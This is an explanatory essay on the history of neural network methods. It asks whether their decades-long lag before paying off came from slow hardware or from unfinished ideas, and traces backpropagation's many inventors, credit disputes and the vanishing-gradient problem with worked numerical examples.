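# Why Neural Network Methods Took Decades to Pay Off

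## The methods, their dates and the question

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks run today's chatbots, translation services, speech recognisers and image generators, and the field that builds networks with many layers is called deep learning. Researchers had a workable training procedure by 1986 and a good network design for images by 1989, but most of the computing world paid little attention until 2012. Other methods also took time to gain attention, some fifteen years or more.

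Neural network methods took decades to pay off, and practitioners still argue about how much of the delay was due to slow computers and how much to unfinished ideas. The answer matters for current research. If the ideas were sound and only needed faster computers, then AI research moves largely at the pace of hardware. If the ideas were themselves unfinished, better hardware would not have been enough. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, told an interviewer that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that another age of research would begin in 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

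### How a network learns

A network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, which sit in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

It then outputs f(z), where f is a fixed nonlinear function. If f were linear, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. For decades f was usually an S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + e^−z). Since about 2010 it has more often been the rectified linear unit (ReLU) or a variant of it. ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training changes only the weights, and the rest of the network stays fixed.

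MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) uses the example of a program that picks out pictures of hot dogs. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives 10,000 brightness values, one for each unit in the bottom layer. The next few layers have a few thousand units each, and the top layer has two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". If the second layer has 3,000 units, the connections between the bottom two layers alone have 30 million weights.

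Nobody knows good values for 30 million weights in advance, so training starts from random ones. The training set consists of examples, here pictures with the right answers attached. The program shows the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes an error. It then computes the gradient, the list of numbers saying how much the error changes when each weight changes slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in the review *Deep learning*, compare the average error to a hilly landscape, where stepping against the gradient is the steepest way down. In practice, programmers estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time, which is noisier but takes far less computation than using the full set for every step. Afterwards they test the network on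 a separate set of examples not used in training.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus, starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers. A toy network with one unit per layer and no activation function can show the steps. Its input is x = 2 and its weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. The hidden unit (any unit between input and output) gives h = w₁x = 1, and the output is y = w₂h = 3. If the right answer is 2 and the error is defined as half the squared difference, the error is 0.5.

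- At the output, the error changes at the rate y − 2 = 1.
- For the upper weight, multiply that rate by what came in from below: 1 × h = 1.
- To get down to the hidden unit, multiply by the weight on the connection: 1 × w₂ = 3.
- For the lower weight, multiply again by what came in: 3 × x = 6.

The gradient is therefore 6 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. Subtracting a hundredth of its gradient from each weight gives w₁ = 0.44 and w₂ = 2.99. The output falls to about 2.63, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.2.

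Backpropagation finds the whole gradient in one backward sweep, which takes about as much computation as two forward runs. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would also work, but it would take 30 million runs for a single step of the hot dog program. A weakness of backpropagation, visible even in the toy, is that every layer multiplies the signal by another factor as it travels down, and in a deep network many small factors can shrink it to almost nothing.

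### Counting the calculation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training a simple network takes about six FLOP per weight for each example, two to calculate the network's output and four to calculate how to adjust its weights. Training a network with 30 million weights on a million pictures, each used ten times, therefore takes about 1.8 million billion FLOP.

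Whether that is a lot depends on the machine. A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip developed to draw video game scenes, which takes a great many small calculations done side by side. Training a neural network is mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers and splits up in the same way. The graphics-chip maker NVIDIA released a general programming interface for its GPUs in 2007, and within a few years researchers were writing neural networks for them. *What is deep learning?*, the opening chapter of a 2017 textbook by François Chollet published by Manning, gives figures for comparing machines. A $1,000 gaming GPU from the end of 2015 could do at most 6.6 trillion operations a second, about 350 times more than a laptop of the day. At full speed it would finish the training run above in under five minutes, while the laptop would need a little over a day. Ordinary processors had become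 about 5,000 times faster between 1990 and 2010, so a machine from 1990 would have needed fifteen years or more.

### Six methods and their lags

Backpropagation is one of six methods whose histories are well enough documented to compare. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image or other grid-like data, so it can recognize a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a network design for sequences such as speech. It reads one item at a time and has memory cells that hold a value until a learned gate clears it. A neural language model predicts the next word of a text and represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar words getting similar lists. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise.

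Unlike the other methods, Q-learning does not require a neural network. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and it estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. In its simplest form, it keeps these estimates in a table with one entry for every action in every situation. It became famous only when researchers replaced the table with a deep network.

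A method's lag is the number of years between its invention and its payoff. The invention date is the year someone first described the method in a form others could use. The payoff is the first result or product with which the method clearly beat its rivals on a task of wide practical importance.

| Method | Invention date | Payoff | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 2012, recognising objects in photographs | 26 |
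| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012, recognising objects in photographs | 23 |
| Long short-term memory | 1997 | 2015, speech recognition | 18 |
| Q-learning | 1989 | 2015, video games played from the screen image | 26 |
| Neural language models | 2003 | 2018, pretrained models for many language tasks | 15 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020, realistic image generation | 5 |

These are conventional dates, and people contest several of them. LeCun and colleagues note that various groups discovered backpropagation independently during the 1970s and 1980s. Indiana University's timeline, *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, dates the neural language model to 2000, the year of its first conference paper.

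The payoff column needs as much care. The 2012 entry refers to ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on more than a million labelled ones. A convolutional network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo. That result fills two rows of the table because the network was trained with backpropagation. The later payoffs also used backpropagation, so the six rows are not six independent cases. Some of the winning systems also departed from the original design. The language models of 2018 owed much to pretraining (training on a large general body of text before adapting the model to a particular task) and to a newer architecture, the transformer. Q-learning's payoff was in playing video games, which is hardly a task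 of wide practical importance, so a strict judge would give it a later date or none.

The lags depend on what counts as a payoff. LeCun and colleagues report that by the late 1990s a document reader built on a convolutional network was processing over 10% of cheques in the United States. Counting that as the payoff would give a lag of under ten years. The table does not count it because the success was limited to reading characters, a narrow task, and most computer-vision researchers kept ignoring convolutional networks until 2012. Under a stricter standard that required reaching the general public, the payoff for diffusion models would come in 2022, a lag of seven years.

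### Two readings and two tests

One reading of these dates is that the ideas had to wait for enough computing power. MIT Technology Review gives this account of backpropagation, saying that Hinton and two colleagues showed in 1986 that it could train deep networks, but that computing power took another 26 years to grow enough to fulfil the promise of the discovery. Some support for this reading comes from people who built the systems. *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes the 2012 ImageNet winner as basically the same kind of convolutional network that LeCun's group had been developing for years, with "a few novelties". It also describes early speech recognisers that ran on special-purpose hardware and were competitive with the best methods of their day, which suggests that neural networks could do well whenever they had enough processing power. This account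 usually includes data too. The Manning chapter calls data and hardware the real bottlenecks of the 1990s and 2000s.

But the same chapter also supports the other reading, that crucial refinements came late as well. A refinement is a later change to a known method that keeps its basic idea. According to the chapter, nobody had a reliable way to train very deep networks until the late 2000s, because the training signal faded as it passed down through the layers. Most networks had only one or two layers of learned features and could not outperform simpler methods. Around 2009 and 2010 came better bending functions, better starting weights and better rules for taking the downhill steps. None of these needed a new chip. A rectified linear unit takes less computation than the S-shaped curve it replaced, and a programmer could easily have written one in 1990.

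According to the University of Waterloo slides, Hinton gave four reasons for the delay. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and the researchers had chosen their starting weights badly and used the wrong type of non-linearity (the bending function f). This list doesn't show how much each reason mattered, or whether fixing one problem without the others would have helped.

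The binding constraint on a method is the ingredient that would have brought the payoff forward if it had arrived earlier and the others had stayed the same. No one can test directly what a modern GPU would have changed in 1989, but two experiments come close.

In the compute test, an experimenter rebuilds an old network as its inventors described it and gives it far more compute than they had. If it now performs well, a lack of compute was holding it back. The experimenter has to use the extra compute for something such as a larger network or longer training, because running the same training faster leaves the error unchanged. If the extra compute is used to train on more examples, the test becomes partly a test of data.

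The refinement test adds modern refinements, such as better activation functions and starting weights, but keeps the network small enough and the training short enough for a machine of the period. A large improvement means that better knowledge alone would have helped at the time.

The two tests can give the same verdict because compute and refinements are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of adding more of the other. Fixing the fading signal does little for a network limited to two layers, and a machine that can run twenty layers is wasted if the signal dies after three. Suppose, for simplicity, that performance is the product of compute and the quality of the method, and that both grow from 1 to 10. Increasing either one alone raises performance from 1 to 10, while increasing both raises it to 100. The two separate gains of 9 make up only 18 of the 99 points gained,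 and the other 81 come from the combination. If the payoff required a performance of 10, either improvement would have been enough, and both count as binding constraints. If it required 50, neither would have been enough alone, even though both tests show a tenfold improvement. So it matters whether a re-run old network improves enough to have beaten its rivals.

A third possible reading is that the refinements came late because compute did. The Manning chapter argues that experiment guides this field more than theory does, so new algorithms become possible only when the data and hardware exist to try them. Someone whose training runs take days can try few variations, and some faults show up only in networks too large for the machines of the time. If so, the refinement test can succeed and still mislead, because it applies the results of thousands of later experiments to the 1989 network.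 A researcher in 1989 could have run the improved network but might never have found the improvement.

The rectified linear unit fits this account, though not perfectly. According to *Deep Learning for AI*, neuroscientists had long proposed such a function and some earlier convolutional networks had used it. Researchers were surprised by how easily it let deep networks train. They make that kind of finding by training deep networks repeatedly, which fast machines make easier. But a patient person with a slow machine and a five-layer network may also have been able to make it in 1995, and hardly anyone may have been looking. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how much compute the discovery took and whether anyone had that much available when the idea was first within reach.

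## Deciding when a method was invented

The 26-year lag for backpropagation starts in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described it in the journal *Nature*. Rumelhart and Hinton later said that other people had found it before them. Control engineers were computing gradients backwards in 1960, a Finnish student wrote out a general procedure in 1970, and an American student put one in a doctoral thesis in 1974. Counting from those years to 2012 gives a lag of 52, 42 or 38 years. An early date makes it seem that the method was already complete and only needed faster computers, so we should check what each version could do.

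### Backward gradients in control theory

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft, at the lowest cost. Suppose that a single number x(t) describes the aircraft at step t, that u(t) is the control setting, and that a known rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). The cost J depends on the final state x(T). The adjoint method computes λ(t), which says how much J changes when x(t) changes slightly. It starts at the end and works back:

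- λ(T) = dJ/dx(T)
- λ(t) = λ(t+1) × ∂f/∂x(t)
- dJ/du(t) = λ(t+1) × ∂f/∂u(t)

If "step" is replaced with "layer", "control setting" with "weight" and "cost" with "error", these lines reproduce the earlier toy network, with the same 1, 3 and 6 on the way down to the lower weight. Liu, whose online history of backpropagation draws on interviews with the pioneers, thinks control theory makes the discovery almost inevitable. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, traces the approach to Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, among others.

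Kelley was working on flight paths, and neither he nor Bryson was trying to train a network. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of LSTM who has written at length about credit in the field, also points to a technical gap. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the 1960s methods passed derivatives from each stage to the one just before it, had no provision for links that skip stages, and saved no work when most of the possible connections were missing. The gap is small for a plain layered network. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that joining all the training examples into a single large network makes training a standard control problem that the old formulas cover. But Stuart Dreyfus, who had published on such gradients in 1962, spelled this out only after backpropagation had become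 famous.

### The name without the gradient

The name "backpropagation" comes from Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s. His 1962 book has a chapter on a "back-propagating error-correction procedure". His units, called perceptrons, output 1 if their weighted sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. He could correct a unit if he knew what it should have output, but nobody can say in advance what a hidden unit should output. So Rosenblatt used rules of thumb to set targets for the hidden units, working back from the errors at the top. According to Liu, he had to make the lower layer learn much more slowly than the upper one to keep the system stable.

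Rosenblatt could not have used the chain rule with these units. A unit whose sum is 0.3 outputs 1, and it still outputs 1 if a small change in a weight moves the sum to 0.31. The output's rate of change is zero, and backpropagation would multiply every signal passing down through the unit by zero. With the S-shaped curve, the output would rise from 0.574 to 0.577, which is enough to determine which way to move the weight.

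Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff came closer to backpropagation. Around 1960 they trained a single unit by gradient descent, measuring its error before the threshold was applied. When they moved to two layers, they kept the threshold between them and spent years looking for a different training rule. Widrow later said that they would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, and that nobody at the time knew the threshold had to be replaced with a smooth curve.

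That last remark is too sweeping. Rosenblatt's own book discusses units with continuous outputs, though he never applied gradient descent to them. In 1967 the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari proposed training many-layered networks by gradient descent, and Schmidhuber reports that Amari and a student did so with a five-layer network that had two trainable layers. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Ukraine had published a working method for deep networks in 1965, but it fitted one layer at a time by regression, so it did not need to send errors backwards.

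### Linnainmaa and Werbos

Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis of 1970 at the University of Helsinki was about rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of every operation, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how thousands of small errors add up. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the errors made at each step, the error in the final result is approximately

ū₁δ₁ + ū₂δ₂ + …

where each ū says how strongly that step affects the result. Linnainmaa computed all the ū values in one backward pass. His procedure worked for any chain of differentiable operations, skipped links included, and the thesis contained program code for it. Mathematicians now call it the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. It is as cheap as backpropagation, which is a special case of it.

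Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that Linnainmaa did not present the reverse mode as an efficient way to compute gradients. His thesis was in Finnish, and it was 1976 before some of its results appeared in English. His work drew little attention until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Specialists in optimisation, who would have had most use for the method, were still overestimating how much computation gradients require. In 1982 Philip Wolfe complained of a "common misconception" that computing a gradient in n variables takes about n + 1 times as much work as evaluating the function.

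Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. He worked out a backward calculation around 1971, partly as a mathematical version of Freud's idea that emotional charge flows back along associations. He also saw that the units had to be differentiable. The main evidence for this story is his interviews, in which he described repeated refusals. His committee wanted theorems first. Marvin Minsky, the most prominent critic of perceptrons, told him that everybody knew a neuron either fires or does not. When Werbos simplified the work, the committee agreed that it was correct but found it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

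Werbos graduated in 1974 with a thesis that used backpropagation to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation. He mentioned neural networks in it but did not train any. A 1978 paper promoted the method but left out the appendix explaining it because of page limits. Werbos first described in print how to use the method for neural networks in 1982.

Yu-Chi Ho, a member of the committee, had written a standard control theory textbook with Bryson. According to Werbos, Ho was among those who doubted that the method would work. If so, an expert in the control version did not recognise its neural network form when a student showed it to him.

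### The version that spread

Rumelhart reached backpropagation in 1982 by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule. He pretended the units were linear, worked out the corrections, and then put the S-shaped curves back in. Hinton objected that the network could not break symmetry, because hidden units that start with identical weights receive identical corrections and stay identical. Random starting weights remove that problem. He also expected training to get stuck in a local minimum, a dip in the error landscape that is not the lowest point. Both men then put the method aside. At a meeting in 1983, Rumelhart had slides ready on backpropagation and another method, and chose to present the other method.

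Hinton returned to backpropagation after more than a year of trouble with the Boltzmann machine, a network with random on-off units that he found more elegant. None of his students would program backpropagation, because real neurons do not send each other decimal numbers, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. His test network had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and had to turn on the output that matched the active input. Hinton expected the hidden units to settle on the eight possible on-off codes. When they did not, he was ready to abandon the method until he saw that the error was zero.

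David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a similar rule for neural networks in 1985. The *Nature* paper followed a year later, with experiments in which the hidden units learned useful features that nobody had programmed. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of methods for computing derivatives with computer programs, attributes backpropagation's popularity mainly to this work.

| Version | What it had | What it lacked | Years to 2012 |
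|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley, 1960 | Backward gradients, stage by stage | Neural networks, links that skip stages | 52 |
| Rosenblatt, 1962 | The name, multilayer networks | Gradients | 50 |
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | The general procedure, with code | Neural networks, readers | 42 |
| Werbos, 1974 | The procedure, a working application | A trained neural network | 38 |
| Werbos, 1982 | A published proposal for networks | Experiments with networks, attention | 30 |
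| Parker and LeCun, 1985 | Learning rules for multilayer networks | Wide readership | 27 |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Experiments showing useful hidden features | Reliable training of deep networks | 26 |

### Why the first researchers missed it

Liu offers several guesses, starting with bad luck and the all-or-none neuron. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had built their 1943 theory of neural networks on this kind of neuron, and it also suited people who thought of learning as constructing logical functions or who wanted to match digital computers. Liu also suggests that researchers were keeping their distance from cybernetics, the older field that included control theory.

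Researchers also distrusted gradient descent, and they continued to after threshold units fell out of use. In a 1991 interview, Minsky remembered Werbos's idea and was still unimpressed. He said that it took "typically 100,000 repetitions" and got stuck in local minima, and that the computers of 1970 had perhaps been too slow and expensive anyway. Liu argues that cheap computing would have dispelled the worry about local minima, because experiments with large networks show that most of them are nearly as good as the best one. On this view, the lack of computing power held the field back indirectly, by keeping researchers from testing a mistaken belief.

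Slow computers did not prevent a toy demonstration in the 1960s, but they made a more persuasive one difficult. Hinton's test network has 48 connections and eight examples. At six operations per weight for each example, a thousand passes through the examples take about 2.3 million operations. The IBM 7094, which Helsinki's researchers could use in Copenhagen for heavy jobs, managed roughly 100,000 floating-point operations a second. It could have run the experiment in under half a minute, or in about 40 minutes with Minsky's 100,000 repetitions. NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that Terrence Sejnowski trained to pronounce English text, reached prime-time television in the 1980s. On the IBM 7094 it would have needed about a second per example, and more than a day for 100,000 of them, at a time when Werbos was signing up for courses partly to get computer hours.

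### Rectifiers, convolutions and skipped layers

Other parts of modern networks are similarly old. Kunihiko Fukushima used the rectified linear unit in a network for visual features in 1969, 43 years before the 2012 ImageNet competition. But the unit later became valuable for training deep networks by backpropagation, which nobody was doing in 1969.

Fukushima's neocognitron of 1979 had the layout of a convolutional network, with layers that detect patterns alternating with layers that shrink the image, but it organised itself by a learning rule other than backpropagation. Schmidhuber's history of convolutional networks in vision contests, *2011* (2021), credits Alex Waibel with first combining convolutions, shared weights and backpropagation, for speech, in 1987. LeCun's group trained such a network on images in 1989. Dating the method from the neocognitron instead of from LeCun's network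 would lengthen its lag from 23 to 33 years, but the method spent that extra decade without the training procedure that later made it win.

Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, are harder to date. Liu finds one in a diagram in Rosenblatt's 1962 book. Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 thesis proposed connections of fixed weight 1.0 to preserve the training signal in networks that read sequences. In May 2015 Schmidhuber's group published Highway Networks, in which each layer turns its input x into

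g(x)·x + t(x)·h(x)

where h is the layer's ordinary calculation and the gates g and t control how much of each part gets through. Setting both gates to 1 leaves x + h(x), the formula of ResNet, which won the ImageNet contest that December. The lag is 53 years from the diagram, 24 from the thesis and seven months from the Highway Network. The diagram did not tell anyone that such a connection would make hundreds of layers trainable, so the longest of these lags means very little.

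### The quarrel over credit

Schmidhuber's annotated history dates nearly every basic idea of deep learning to before 2000 and credits many of them to a laboratory in Munich where he worked. He acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest and says that he knows the history better than most. His dates also fit the view that hardware caused the delay, which is reflected in his section title "It's the Hardware, Stupid!". If the ideas were complete by 1991, slow computers are the natural explanation for the delay over the next twenty years.

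There is less disagreement about the invention of backpropagation than the tone of the debate suggests. When the Honda Prize credited Hinton with inventing it, Schmidhuber published a long protest. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's reply that he had never claimed the invention, that Rumelhart had found it independently "long after people in other fields", and that his own part was to show clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations. The remaining dispute is over whether the 1980s researchers corrected their citations once they knew of the earlier work, which does not affect the date of the invention.

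The argument resumed when Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, chiefly for the Boltzmann machine and the Hopfield network, a memory network from 1982. In March 2025, Schmidhuber called it a Nobel Prize "for plagiarism" in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a mailing-list notice for a discussion of the prize. He wrote that Amari had published essentially the same memory network in 1972, and that the laureates had ignored both this and the Ukrainian work on deep networks. He granted that the committee's background paper correctly cites Linnainmaa and Werbos on backpropagation. Gary Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* presents the case for Werbos, arguing that good marketing does not confer priority, and quotes a long-time defender of Hinton who agreed that the committee did not know the history very well. Michael Bronstein, a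 machine learning researcher, thought the committee had made the right choice, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AI expert Michael Bronstein* (2024).

In June 2026 Schmidhuber published "Munich 1991", with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI, who wrote that nearly every core building block of modern systems had appeared within a few months of that year. The most useful reply was akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*. It accepts much of the genealogy, including a formal equivalence between one of Schmidhuber's 1991 networks and a simplified transformer. But it argues that the 2017 transformer added a particular combination of parts, a training recipe and a design suited to the hardware, and that the earlier idea did not do the same job without them. This objection matters for measuring the lag because it implies that the method that paid off was not the one invented in 1991.

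### What repeated discovery shows

Griewank's list of people who found the reverse mode adds several from outside neural network research. Gerardi Ostrowski, a chemical engineer, used it about five years before Linnainmaa, and Bernt Speelpenning reached it through compiler design in 1980. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, meaning that more than one person makes them independently. If ten people can find an idea without help, it seems that something other than ideas was scarce.

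But each rediscovery also shows that earlier work had failed to reach someone who needed it. Rumelhart spent months reading everything he could find on neural networks and did not come across the work of Linnainmaa or Werbos. A long list of inventors therefore shows that people with the right training and problem could find the idea, but also that few of the people who needed it had it.

Of the people on the list who were trying to train neural networks, only Werbos and, on a generous reading, Amari date from between 1957 and 1981. Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hoff tried for years in that period and failed. Between 1982 and 1985, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun all succeeded independently. The discovery had probably become easier, since three successes would be unlikely to fall so close together otherwise. Computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper since 1970, by Schmidhuber's estimate, and smooth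 units had become more familiar, but three cases are too few to show how much each change contributed.

Better communication in 1970 would not necessarily have made the 2012 breakthrough happen sooner. Backpropagation was famous from 1986, and the breakthrough still took another 26 years, so other things were missing. An earlier start would have helped only if researchers had used the extra years to find some of them.

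### Three dates instead of one

Distinguishing three dates clears up much of the confusion. The first statement is the earliest document in any field that contains the calculation. For backpropagation, this is 1970, or 1960 if the stage-by-stage version counts. This date is the right one for giving credit. The first working demonstration is the earliest published run in which the method does the job that later made it matter. For backpropagation, that job is learning useful hidden features in a network, and the date is 1986. This date is the best one for measuring lags, because from then on others could copy something that worked.

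Dating a method from its demonstration tends to understate the delay, because demonstrations need computers. If the 16 years between 1970 and 1986 passed partly because backpropagation needed cheaper machines, counting from 1986 omits that part of the delay. Giving the earlier date as well, and explaining those 16 years separately, corrects this.

An idea has become common knowledge once people stop reinventing it independently, and that date varies by field. Liu says that nobody needed to reinvent backpropagation after the 1986 paper. But Griewank reinvented it in the summer of 1987, when a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

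## Vanishing gradients and how they were overcome

The vanishing gradient is the fading of the training signal in deep networks. For about twenty years after 1986, it kept most networks to one or two hidden layers. Researchers had explained the problem by 1994, but most of the fixes date from 2006 to 2015, and several are a single line of arithmetic.

### Why the signal fades

Consider a chain of layers with one unit each, with weights w, sums z and outputs f(z) as before. Let z₀ be the sum in a unit near the bottom and z₁₀ the sum ten layers higher. By the chain rule,

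∂E/∂z₀ = ∂E/∂z₁₀ × w₁f′(z₀) × w₂f′(z₁) × … × w₁₀f′(z₉)

where E is the error and f′ is the slope of f. Every layer therefore multiplies the signal by a weight and a slope. The S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−z), called the sigmoid, has the slope f(z)(1 − f(z)). This is 0.25 when the unit outputs 0.5, and it is smaller everywhere else: 0.09 at an output of 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.99. With weights of size 1, ten layers shrink the signal to at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth. The upper layers can finish learning before the bottom layer has moved noticeably from its random starting weights.

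Exploding gradients are the opposite case. If the weights are 8 and the units stay near the middle of the curve, each layer doubles the gradient, and ten layers multiply it by 1,024. A single training step can then move the weights in the lower layers far from any useful value.

A weight of 4 would offset a slope of 0.25, but larger weights also push units onto the flat parts of the curve, where the slope is smaller. Hochreiter works out this trade-off in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (1998). For a unit whose only input is 1, the sum equals the weight, and the product of weight and slope peaks at about 0.22, near a weight of 1.5. At a weight of 8, the product is only 0.003. Raising the learning rate (the size of the training steps) does not help either, because it enlarges the steps of all layers alike and leaves the lower ones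 just as far behind.

### The diagnosis

Sepp Hochreiter first analysed the vanishing gradient problem in his 1991 German-language diploma thesis in Munich. He studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and reuse the same weights at every step. A recurrent network that has read a hundred items is in effect a hundred layers deep, so the problem shows up even in networks with only a few units.

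His 1998 article reports how severe the problem was on a task where the network had to remember the first symbol of a string to predict the last one. With a gap of four steps, a standard gradient method learned the task in up to 78% of runs. With a gap of ten steps, it never learned the task, even after five million training strings, although the network had only 144 weights.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, reached a more general result with a single unit that feeds its output back to itself:

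x(t) = tanh(w·x(t−1) + h(t))

Here h(t) is the input, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at its centre. If w is greater than 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative, and can store one yes-or-no fact. To hold this fact despite noise, the unit must return to its stable state after a small disturbance. The gradient measures the effect of such disturbances, so it shrinks as they fade. With w = 1.25, a value from their experiments, the stable states are at about ±0.71, and each step multiplies a small change by 0.62. After twenty steps, less than one ten-thousandth of the change is left. They proved that a system of this kind can store information robustly or learn efficiently by gradient descent, but not both.

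Faster computers did little to overcome vanishing gradients, because the error signal shrinks exponentially with depth. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) estimates that GPU-based computers had a million times the power of desktop machines of the early 1990s, and that this let errors travel "a few layers further down" in traditional networks. If each layer keeps a quarter of the signal and training time grows as the signal shrinks, a million times more computing power allows only ten extra layers. That was sometimes enough, as Dan Cireşan's plain deep networks showed in 2010, but it would not have made networks of a hundred layers trainable. The long short-term memory cell avoided the decay across time steps, and networks for images needed other fixes.

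### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way around the problem. They trained each layer separately, from the bottom up, on images without labels, so no signal had to cross more than one layer. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, showed that a simpler building block, the autoencoder, works nearly as well. It turns an input x into a code h and tries to rebuild the input from the code:

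h = f(Wx + b), x̂ = f(Wᵀh + c)

where W holds the weights, Wᵀ is the same table of weights turned on its side, and b and c are adjustable constants. Training reduces the difference between x̂ and x. The program then feeds the codes into a second autoencoder, and so on up the stack. Finally it adds an output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples with ordinary backpropagation. This early pretraining used the images of the task itself, whereas later pretraining used large general datasets.

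Bengio and Lamblin's group compared five networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In a second experiment they limited the top hidden layer to 20 units.

| Network | Test error | Test error with 20 top units |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, pretrained by Hinton's method | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Three hidden layers, pretrained as autoencoders | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Three hidden layers, pretrained one at a time with labels | 2.0% | 1.9% |
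| Three hidden layers, no pretraining | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| One hidden layer, no pretraining | 1.9% | 5.0% |

In the first experiment, the deep network without pretraining did worse than the shallow one, as was common at the time. But it fitted its training examples almost perfectly, which would be odd if gradient descent had failed. The group proposed that the top layers formed a wide, shallow network that could fit the digits even from the scrambled version passed up by poorly trained lower layers. In the second experiment, the group tested this by making the top layer too small to fit the digits alone. Training error without pretraining then rose from 0.004% to 0.59%, while the networks pretrained without labels still reached zero.

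Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), later put more weight on a different benefit of pretraining, which is that it steers the network towards solutions that work better on new examples.

Pretraining did not require a large computer. According to Schmidhuber's survey, Dana Ballard stacked autoencoders in 1987, but on a task that did not need a deep network, so the benefit was hard to see. Schmidhuber pretrained a stack of recurrent networks in 1991. A persuasive demonstration needed more computation. Hinton's digit network took about a week on a 3 GHz processor from 2006, and would have taken well over a decade on a 1990 desktop.

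### Starting weights

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked what was wrong with ordinary training in the first place. Their answer starts from a unit that adds up n products of inputs and weights. If the weights are random, independent and zero on average, the variance (the average squared size) of the sum is n × Var(w) times that of the inputs. The signal therefore keeps its size on the way up if n × Var(w) = 1. The same reasoning applies on the way down, with n now the number of units in the layer above. Their compromise between the two conditions is

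Var(w) = 2/(n_below + n_above)

The usual practice had been to draw each weight uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. This makes n × Var(w) equal to 1/3, so the signal's variance falls to a third at each layer, even if the activation function has a slope of 1. After ten layers, the signal is about 1/243 of its original size.

The test networks had five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. One task was to name the shapes in a small image of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. With tanh units, the new starting weights cut the error on this task from 27.2% to 15.6%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes (55.9% to 52.9%), and on digits (1.76% to 1.64%). The sigmoid network had an error of 82.6% on the shapes task, close to the 89% expected from random guessing among the nine possible answers.

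The shrinking slope explains only part of the sigmoid's failure. At the start of training, the features from the lower layers are random, so the output layer does better to ignore them, and gradient descent pushes the outputs of the top hidden units towards zero. A tanh unit can keep learning there because its curve is steep around zero, but a sigmoid unit's output approaches zero only at the flat end of its curve, where almost no error signal gets through. The top hidden layer slowly recovered in networks with four hidden layers but never did in networks with five. Glorot and Bengio also found that with the old starting weights, the tanh network's weight gradients were about equal in all layers at first. A weight's gradient is the product of the error signal from above, which shrinks on the way down, and the activity from below, which shrinks on the way up, so the two effects offset each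 other.

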